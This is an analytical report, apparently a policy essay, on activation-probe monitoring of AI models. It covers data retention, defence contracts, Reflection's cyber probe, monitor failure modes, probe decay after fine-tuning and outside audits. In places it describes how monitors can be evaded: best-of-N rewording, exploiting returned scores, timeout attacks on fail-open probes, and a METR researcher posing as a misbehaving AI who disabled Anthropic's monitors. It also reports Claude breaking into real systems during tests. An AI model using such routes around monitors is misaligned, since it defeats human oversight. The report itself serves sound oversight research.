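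Automated detection can continue after either kind of opt-out. Microsoft may still check prompts and answers as they pass through. Anthropic writes in *Covered Models* that its real-time safety classifiers apply to all traffic, including traffic it doesn't store. A probe would suit this arrangement well because it reads activations while the model runs and needs no stored text.

If the text is gone after an alert, nobody can read the conversation to check whether the alert was right. In the earlier example, only 1.8% of alerts were correct, so an operator who could not check them would have to ignore most of them or penalise many innocent customers. Microsoft has warned that detection may be less accurate without human review.

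Deleting the text also hides attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits a harmful request hundreds of times with small changes until one version gets past the safeguards. Each request may look unremarkable alone. If an operator kept the probe's scores after deleting the text, a run of scores just below the threshold from one account would be suspicious, but investigators would still have to guess what the user had asked.

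On Azure, an approved customer can check that storage for abuse monitoring is off by looking up a property called "ContentLogging", which should read "false". The property doesn't show which programs read the activations. Deleting prompts doesn't necessarily remove every internal trace of them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a cache that holds "key-value representations", numbers the model computes from its activations, for up to 24 hours so that Gemini can respond faster. Customers can turn this cache off.

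Anthropic's solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves conversations in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic announced it on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks. The customer can store the records under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these records for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

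Anthropic planned to phase in the service from the autumn. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models. AWS has promised this on Bedrock through December 31, 2026.

The service lets Anthropic design and run the monitor while the customer sees the alerts. This works well against someone who has stolen an employee's password, because the customer's security staff know what normal work looks like and want to catch the intruder. It works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the alerts then go to the company responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still run, but they are worst at catching misuse spread over many sessions, which is the reason Anthropic gave for storing data.

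### The US Defense Department

A developer may want to monitor a government customer's conduct, and the customer may have good reasons to deny the developer access. OpenAI and Anthropic have handled this conflict in nearly opposite ways.

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and involves staff with security clearances. The models may run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field).

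Restricting the model to the cloud lets OpenAI refit a classifier when the model changes and see what the classifier flags. If the model ran on a drone, OpenAI might have no connection to it. The announcement doesn't identify whose cloud the department uses or mention activations, so it is not public whether the classifiers include probes.

OpenAI writes that this design lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the limits, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the contract clauses that OpenAI has published allow "all lawful purposes", with some restrictions, but contain nothing about classifiers or who controls them, so outsiders have only OpenAI's description of that arrangement. Second, a classifier would struggle to recognise some of the forbidden uses. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a named person's movements, the request could be lawful intelligence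 work or surveillance of an American, depending on who the person is and what legal authority the analyst has. The text and the activations need not contain that information. A probe might flag the topic, but someone with the right clearance would have to investigate the rest.

Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, the version of its model that the department used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Claude Gov has a "limited monitoring safeguard", which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't intervene or change what the model does. Anthropic banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare only by contract. It couldn't enforce the bans technically or directly see how the department used the model. In an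 April filing, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it had no "kill switch".

The order doesn't specify whether the safeguard monitors text or activations, or who looks at the scores. Even a perfect detector would have been of little use to Anthropic under these conditions, because it could have scored every prompt accurately without informing the company or stopping the model.

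The dispute began when the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to drop its two bans. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk. Its justification relied heavily on the claim, which it later backed away from, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery. The California court found that Anthropic had no such access and ruled largely in its favour in August. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation in a parallel case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

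A developer that monitors classified use needs some of the access that the government treated as a danger in Anthropic's case. Its software has to read the prompts, and its staff have to update that software. If the monitor can block an answer, the developer can also interrupt a military task. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI says it keeps control of safeguards that might well give it a limited veto, yet the department signed an agreement with it. Either the department objects less to such access than the dispute suggests, or OpenAI's control is narrower in practice than its announcement implies, and the public record doesn't show which.

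The evidence on the two companies also differs in quality. Both sides in a lawsuit accepted the facts about Claude Gov, whereas OpenAI published its account the day after reaching the agreement and revised it two days later to add contract language on surveillance.

### Selling probe scores to customers

An ordinary business customer can't run a probe on a closed model, because the customer has access to neither the model's activations nor its weights. The customer could instead run the conversation through an open-weight model and probe that model. This might reveal that a user was asking for malicious software, but it would be poor evidence of whether the closed model was deceiving anyone, because the activations would come from a different model.

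Some products already give customers the results of a developer's or host's monitoring. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends customers flags, and Microsoft has offered Azure customers statistics on harmful requests by user and category, which they can keep in their own database. Neither company describes its product as providing probe scores or activations.

A developer could go further and return its probe's score with every answer, so that the customer could choose its own threshold. A bank might have 200,000 sessions over ten days, of which 20 are harmful. At a low threshold, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the probe would flag 18 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. At a higher threshold, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%, it would flag 12 harmful sessions and about 40 harmless ones. A bank with a large security team might prefer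 the low threshold, and a small firm the higher one. Either could combine the score with things the developer doesn't know, such as whether the employee works in security testing.

Scores would also help attackers. Someone who can see the score can reword a harmful request repeatedly, keeping each change that lowers the score, without learning the probe's weights. The developer could reduce this risk by rounding scores or by sending them, after a delay, only to a vetted customer's security team. The customer would still have to trust that the score came from the probe the developer described and from the model the customer was using.

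Returning activations to customers would let them build monitors for their own purposes. A law firm could label a few hundred examples in which a model was about to disclose one client's information to another, fit a probe to them and run it on every session. But the data would be bulky, and developers would worry about what activations reveal about the model.

A cheaper option would be for the law firm to send its labelled examples to the developer, which would fit the probe, run it beside the model and return only the scores. A linear probe with 5,120 weights takes up about 10 kilobytes, so the developer could easily store one for each customer. The firm would choose what the probe looks for without receiving any activations. But it would have to either show the developer its examples, which might be confidential, or write artificial ones, in which case the probe might work less well on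 real cases.

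## Hosts of open-weight models running their own monitors

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can build any activation monitor it likes without the developer's permission, because it has the weights and controls the memory that holds the activations. It can also choose not to run a monitor.

Reflection AI, an American start-up, has built a monitor for Beam, its 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), the company released Beam's weights in October 2026 and is aiming the model at American businesses that already use cheap Chinese open models. The monitor followed in November.

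### Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection's researchers describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, looks for requests for help with cyberattacks and answers that provide it. At every token of the prompt and the answer, it reads 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam and condenses them into 64 numbers. It uses these to update a state of 128 numbers, which acts as its memory of the session. It then computes a score from the state, much as a linear probe does from activations. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth of Beam's.

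The memory is of a type called a minGRU. Each number m in the state changes at token t according to

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ

where c is a new value and g, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the new value replaces the old one. The probe computes both from the current token. Suppose one number tracks harmful intent and stands at 0.8 after a request for malicious software. A thousand tokens of neutral code with g = 0.0001 and c = 0 would only lower it to 0.72, so the probe would still remember the request. If Beam then refused, five tokens with g = 0.5 and c = 0 would bring it down to about 0.023, and the alert would end.

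To teach the probe this behaviour, Reflection split long agent sessions into pieces, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each piece by answering a fixed set of questions about Reflection's cyber policy, so a refusal in the middle of an attack counts as harmless. The training set had over a million pieces from 52,387 sessions. When the researchers instead gave each session a single label, the probe became slightly better at identifying harmful sessions but much worse at locating the harm within them. Its score for locating harm fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.60–0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

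Over half of the training sessions were "deployment data". A probe trained only on synthetic sessions scored 0.70 on deployment sessions and sessions bought from vendors, while one trained on a mixture of all three scored 0.84. A host that promises its customers zero data retention would have no deployment sessions to train on.

Reflection set the alert thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On separate test sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful pieces and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. A text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, detected 72.7% of harmful pieces.

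The gap almost disappears for whole sessions, where the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's advantage was therefore mainly in finding more of the harm within each session. But with stricter thresholds, meant to flag only 1% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 64.9%. The comparison also favours the probe in that it learned from labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model given only the written policy.

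False alarms were much rarer in ordinary work. The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%), while Kimi K3, which judged each session as a whole, flagged one. At the probe's rate, a host with 100,000 such sessions a day would get about 560 false alerts daily, so it would probably still want a text monitor as a second stage.

The researchers also replayed 1,282 successful attacks on Beam by an automated red-teaming tool, and the probe missed 87. The result is promising, but the tool had attacked Beam without the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks to the probe.

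The probe slowed the system more than its size would suggest, because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. Reflection served Beam on four of Nvidia's B300 processors. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of these four reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running it on a separate fifth processor reduced output by only 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%. A host short of processors would probably run the probe on one already serving the model.

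### What Reflection has released

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Beam's weights are on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Reflection provides instructions for connecting the probe to SGLang and vLLM, two common programs for serving models. FutureSearch contrasts this with Goodfire, an interpretability company that built similar monitors for Kimi K3 but did not openly release its integration.

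The paper doesn't specify a licence for the probe's weights. It describes the training data but doesn't provide them, and it omits the 42 detailed policy questions from the published instructions for the text monitors. Someone with Beam and the probe's weights could therefore measure the probe's errors on their own examples, but couldn't repeat its training or fully check what Reflection counted as harmful. The paper doesn't name any host that runs the probe on customers' traffic.

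### Undercurrent and the choice of what happens when a probe fails

Connecting a probe to a busy server is harder than computing the probe's score. vLLM processes tokens from many users' requests together in one large table, and the arrangement of the rows changes at every step, so a probe that reads the wrong row will score another customer's tokens.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that identifies the request and token each row of activations belongs to. The library is licensed under Apache 2.0 and includes no trained probes, so the host has to supply them. The host lists its probes in a short text file, which specifies what each one reads and whether it runs inline or asynchronously. An inline probe returns its result while the model is generating and can stop the answer. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and returns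 its result when it finishes, without delaying the model.

If an asynchronous probe can't keep up with the model, its queue fills up, and the host can either discard some activations or make the model wait. Khatri tested both options with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. Making the model wait preserved every activation but cut output by 53%. Discarding activations kept the model at nearly full speed, but about half of them never reached the probe, and a host doing this could still truthfully claim to monitor every session.

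The host can set a time limit for an inline probe and decide what happens if the probe exceeds it or crashes. The answer can either continue unchecked (failing open) or stop (failing closed). Khatri considers failing open suitable for quality monitors, and failing closed suitable where an unchecked answer would be worse than an incomplete one.

Suppose a host serves a million answers a day and its probe fails on one in a thousand. Failing closed would cut off 1,000 answers a day, nearly all of them harmless. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the failures are random, failing open would let through one extra harmful answer every ten days. Many businesses would accept that, but the failures may not be random. An attacker who discovered that very long prompts made the probe time out could use them to get around a monitor that fails open.

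The setting therefore determines whether a monitor failure interrupts service for the host's customers or leaves the people an attack might harm less protected. The host chooses it in one line of a file that neither group normally sees, and has an obvious commercial reason to fail open.

A host that chooses to fail closed may still lose that protection. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent by default drops the time limit and the fallback that goes with it, and logs a warning that someone has to read. On vLLM, waiting for one slow probe also delays every other request in the same batch, so Khatri's documentation advises busy hosts against using these timed waits, which failing closed depends on.

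Undercurrent isn't ready for a model like Beam. Its vLLM support is experimental, and Khatri has validated it only with the model running in a single worker process. Reflection split Beam across four processors. Khatri measured the library's effect on speed with GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on a laptop.

### Monitors that go stale after an update

Hosts often modify the models they download, by compressing them to save memory or by training them further (fine-tuning them) on examples from their own business. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* presents the ability to fork and customise open software as a strength, but a probe fitted to the original model may give wrong results on the modified one.

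Evan Duan of the University of Michigan tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* He used two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. He trained the probes on the original models, froze them, and measured how well they worked after twelve kinds of model update. Using six layers and five training samples for each probe gave 2,520 usable comparisons.

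Duan's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. He counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable. LoRA, the fine-tuning method he used, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA does the same on a compressed model.

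| Update | Median change in AUC | Comparisons with a big drop | Probes left unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA, kept separate from the model | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it mostly preserved the activations too, whereas fine-tuning shifted them. Whether the added weights were kept separate or merged made almost no difference, so the training itself caused the damage.

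Some monitors were far more fragile than others. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of comparisons, those for harmful requests in 36%, and those for requests the model should refuse in only 8%. The 57% figure may be inflated, because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to remove personal information. These differences may help explain why Tsatsos found that old probes for unsafe prompts still ranked them well in successor models.

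The loss was usually repairable. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was still there and the old probe was looking in the wrong direction. A cheaper repair needs no labelled examples. The host runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation vector h′ into something close to the old one. The original probe then scores the converted vector:

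s = w·(Ah′) + b

Duan tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair. In all 111, it recovered at least half the lost AUC, which was his fairly lenient standard for success, and it typically recovered more. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

A host of an open-weight model can make this repair itself because it has both versions of the model, but it first has to notice that the probe is stale. A stale probe still produces scores, and the host may mistake the resulting drop in alerts for a drop in attacks. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after compression. A host should also recheck the alert threshold, because Duan's AUC figures don't measure the damage from a threshold that no longer suits the new scores.

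It is unclear how far these results apply to Beam, which is about 70 times the size of Duan's larger model and has a more complicated probe. Reflection ran its speed test on a compressed copy of Beam. Duan's results suggest that compression would do the probe little harm, but a host could easily check this by running its own labelled examples through the copy it serves.

### What could keep a monitor switched on

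Outsiders can verify much of a monitoring claim without the host's cooperation when the weights of both the model and the probe are public. They can measure recall and false alarms, look for kinds of input the probe misses, and test what happens after fine-tuning. No outsider can do this for the closed models of Google, Anthropic or OpenAI without the company's help. But tests of the published files can't establish that a particular host runs the probe, keeps the published threshold or reads the alerts.

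Openness also helps attackers. Someone with a private copy of Beam and its probe could test rewordings against the probe's score without limit or risk of an account ban. An attacker with enough hardware could also run Beam without a monitor. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, makes the same point about Kimi K3, whose safeguards had already failed in a joint British and American assessment. Once the weights were public, people who ran their own copies faced no safeguards from Moonshot's service. A host's monitor can therefore catch people who rely on that host, including intruders with stolen passwords, but not a well-equipped group running the model on its own machines.

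Apache 2.0 doesn't require a host to monitor anything, and the US government has exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews, FutureSearch reports. In Constantin (2026), *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, Reflection's chief executive argues that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". A host that owns a model in this sense can also remove its monitor.

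A developer could add conditions to the licence. OpenAI published a separate usage policy alongside the Apache licence for its open-weight models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot chose a restrictive licence for Kimi K3. NVIDIA comes closest to a rule about monitors, with a warning in the model card for one of its open models to users who disable or weaken a "safety guardrail or associated safety guardrail hyperparameter". A hyperparameter is a setting, so such a clause might cover a host that left its probe running but set the threshold too high to trigger an alert.

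Licence conditions would influence large companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. They would be hard to enforce against other hosts, because the developer can't see what runs on a host's machines. A clause about guardrails might not apply to a probe the developer distributes separately from the model. Strict terms could also drive hosts to a rival model with a permissive licence.

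Companies that rent out processors could make monitoring a condition of service. They are well placed to enforce this because they can cut off customers who don't comply. But a cloud company that rents out bare machines often can't tell which model a customer is running, and finding out would require access that customers pay to avoid giving. The rule would work better on services where the cloud company installs and runs the open model, because it could then switch on the probe for every customer.

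The host's customers may have the most practical way to control its monitoring. A bank that buys access to Beam from a host could require the probe in its contract, along with the version, the threshold, a fail-closed setting and a limit on discarded activations. If the host uses Undercurrent, most of these settings are in a text file that the bank could ask to see.

The bank could also check the scores, which a customer of a closed model can't do. It would keep the text of its sessions, ask the host for the probe's scores, and run a random sample through its own copy of Beam and the probe. Large differences would suggest that the host had changed the model, replaced the probe or invented the scores, though small ones are normal because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The bank could rent the processors for a few hours, so the check doesn't have to be expensive. The contract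 could require the host to deliver all scores as each session ends, so that it can't compute them only for the sessions under review.

Such a contract protects customers who want monitoring, but a customer who plans to misuse the model would look for a host that doesn't offer it. Against such customers, the developer's remaining option is to make the model less dangerous before releasing it, which doesn't depend on the host keeping a monitor on. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3's successor by cutting out hacking data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

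## Outside auditors checking a developer's monitoring

Outsiders need the developer's help to check an activation monitor on a closed model, and some developers have begun to allow outside audits. So far the auditors have worked mainly from documents, code and interviews, which can reveal a lot about a monitor but not how well it reads activations.

### The case for deeper access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed a middle course between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model secret. The developer keeps the model on machines it controls and lets others use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Commercial APIs work this way. Shevlane mainly wanted to prevent misuse.

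Commercial APIs don't expose most of what an auditor would want to see when checking a probe. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, 2023) examines what access outside researchers need for different kinds of study. It proposes research APIs, through which approved researchers could inspect a model's internals, modify them or fine-tune the model without getting a copy of the weights. An auditor could use such an API to submit 1,000 labelled prompts and get back the activations, or just the scores from the developer's probe.

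*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's internals. Black-box testers, who can only query the system and see its outputs, learn nothing about inputs they don't try and often can't tell which part of the system caused a response. White-box auditors can use the internals to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard, and can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to material such as source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

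This last kind of access may be the most important for checking monitors, because auditors can't tell from the weights whether the company has switched a probe on.

It is also the kind that companies have adopted fastest. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. At OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman could read the monitors' instructions, settings and code, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities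 they found in its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

Research APIs for the internals of closed models haven't become standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers that share non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. One of the argument's eight claims is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which would limit the harm they could do in secret. Another is that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. These safeguards, described in an appendix, include monitors that examine records after the event and classifiers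 that block actions.

METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not directly inspect activations or any monitor. For the earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also gave METR other internal materials, written answers and interviews.

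Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Their agreement may not last, because Anthropic's next models will be more capable, and keeping the risk low would then depend more on the same safeguards.

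The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has publicly acknowledged, in general terms, that its monitoring doesn't cover all internal use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It leaves the specifics out of the public report to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. If the withheld examples show these weaknesses, METR could learn from them how easily a model could exploit the gaps, which it couldn't learn from the general admission.

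This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means the public sees the verdict and little of the evidence for it. The verdict still has some value because it was unfavourable to Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any of it and did neither. Anthropic did comment on a draft, and METR made minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

METR had already tested Anthropic's monitoring more directly. According to its June progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

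That conclusion depends on models writing down their plans, and Astra's reasoning already reveals less than Sol's. A model that could plan an evasion without writing about it would be much like the METR researcher, whose notes nobody monitored. Activation monitors might help in that case, but neither METR's review nor its researcher's test shows how well they would work.

A document review can still find faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no".

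Preparing for an audit can also reveal incidents a company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident and found them only in August, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

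### The four AI Assurance Levels

The confidence an audit deserves depends on how much the auditor had to rely on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade that confidence. These are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3 in Charnock and colleagues' paper, which grade access to the model.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor gets some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides, and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

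At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less for granted and examines a wider range of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at either level, for technical and organisational reasons. Auditors need more access at higher levels, and this can extend to model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, governance records and staff interviews.

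A monitoring claim has five parts, and an auditor would need more access to check some than others. The access levels below are rough and assume the auditor wants reasonable evidence for each part, rather than proof that would hold up against a company determined to cheat.

| Part of the claim | What the auditor would examine | Lowest useful level |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the model actually served | Release records, and matching scores from the live service and a reference copy | AAL-2 |
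| It covers the stated traffic | Code, settings and logs for every product and internal use | AAL-2 |
| It detects as well as stated | Probe scores on the auditor's own examples | AAL-1 for test data, AAL-2 for live traffic |
| It leads to action | Alert records, staff interviews and planted test cases | AAL-2 |
| It looks for nothing else | Every program that can read the activations | AAL-4 |

Auditors need the least access to check the detection claim because it concerns only one system. If the developer runs the auditor's examples through the probe and returns the scores, the auditor can calculate recall and the false alarm rate without seeing any weights. The developer could cheat by using a better probe for the test than for the deployed service, but some risk of this is acceptable in an AAL-1 audit.

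Ruling out undisclosed probes is much harder than confirming that a probe exists. An auditor could search the code and find one cyber probe while the company ran another from a repository it hadn't disclosed. Interviews with staff would make an undisclosed probe less likely, but only an audit that rules out deception could exclude one.

On this scale, METR's October review probably falls short of AAL-1 as a check on monitoring, because it relied on a single company document. Rein and Kaufman's work at OpenAI was closer to AAL-2 in coverage, since they could compare what staff told them with the code.

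*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For a probe, these would include the model version, the layer the probe reads and its threshold. Duan found that fine-tuning often damages a probe, so the auditor would have to repeat at least the detection test after each update.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

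A developer may give an auditor a high AUC, which measures only how well a probe ranks examples. An operator has to choose a threshold, and a probe with a high AUC can be useless at a threshold that produces few enough false alarms for the operator to handle.

Gao (2026), of Alibaba Cloud, reports an extreme case in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. An AI agent based on the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of the agent's tools. After the agent had seen the hidden instructions, a probe read its activations and predicted whether it would carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times. The probe had an AUC of 0.922, but with the threshold set to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once.

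An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 8% of harmless sessions score higher than every harmful one, perhaps because they come from security staff who discuss attacks all day, and the other 92% score lower than every harmful one. The AUC is then 0.92. But to keep false alarms to 5% of harmless sessions, the operator has to set the threshold among the scores of that top 8%, which is above every harmful session, so recall is zero.

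Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels this result as having insufficient support. Still, 38 cases are enough to suggest that the probe's recall was low. If its recall had been 8% and the cases were independent, it would have had about a 4% chance of catching none of them.

An auditor also has to ask what a false-positive rate counts. False alarms add up over repeated checks of an agent during one task, as they do over the windows of a long prompt. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task with n checks is

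1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the rate per task is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. To keep that rate at 5% with twenty checks, the operator would need a rate of about 0.26% per check. Real checks aren't independent, so the auditor has to measure the rate on whole tasks.

The number of harmless tasks in the test matters as well. Suppose an auditor runs the probe on m harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. This threshold will be too low only if all m tasks happened to miss the highest-scoring share α of harmless traffic, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability below δ, the auditor needs

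m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

A false-positive rate of 5% with 95% confidence (α = δ = 0.05) requires m = 59 tasks, and a rate of 1% requires 299. In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day, half the monitor's alerts would be correct only if its false-positive rate were 0.009%, and verifying that rate would take about 33,000 independent harmless sessions. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 harmless cases were available to set the threshold. Even a 10% rate requires 29, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

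These calculations assume that the test tasks resemble those the monitor will face. The resemblance apparently wasn't close enough in the AgentDojo test, where thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. An auditor should therefore set the threshold before measuring false alarms on fresh sessions, preferably from live traffic.

Gao also recommends comparing a probe with a monitor that uses only the text visible at the same moment. A model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information about the future that isn't already in that input. A probe may still extract the information with less compute or from fewer examples. If a text monitor does equally well, the developer has less reason to make everyone depend on data that only it can see.

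Activations did help substantially in two of Gao's four tests. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% of high-stakes inputs and 72% of the cases in which a model was about to refuse a request. Those rates are lower than a reader would expect from the monitors' AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935. Gao did not find enough evidence in any of the four tests to validate a complete alarm policy. The tests were small and didn't involve the probes that Google, Anthropic or OpenAI run, but an auditor could ask the same questions about those probes.

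### Payment, choice and the right to publish

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, and an AI auditor paid the same way might hesitate to risk losing a large customer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for a recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

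Anthropic nevertheless chooses its evaluators, which include METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. A company that chooses its own auditors may avoid those likely to be harsh. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the industry. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Several of its contributors work for METR or other organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, although these proposals would also constrain their employers.

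Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges notes that METR discloses "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

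METR's October review is some evidence against the charge that social ties make it lenient. The objection about staffing has more force. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and a full check of monitoring would have to cover many products and internal systems that change constantly. The objection about authority is the strongest, because METR can't fix the problem through good conduct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a developer, unlike a bank, can remove them.

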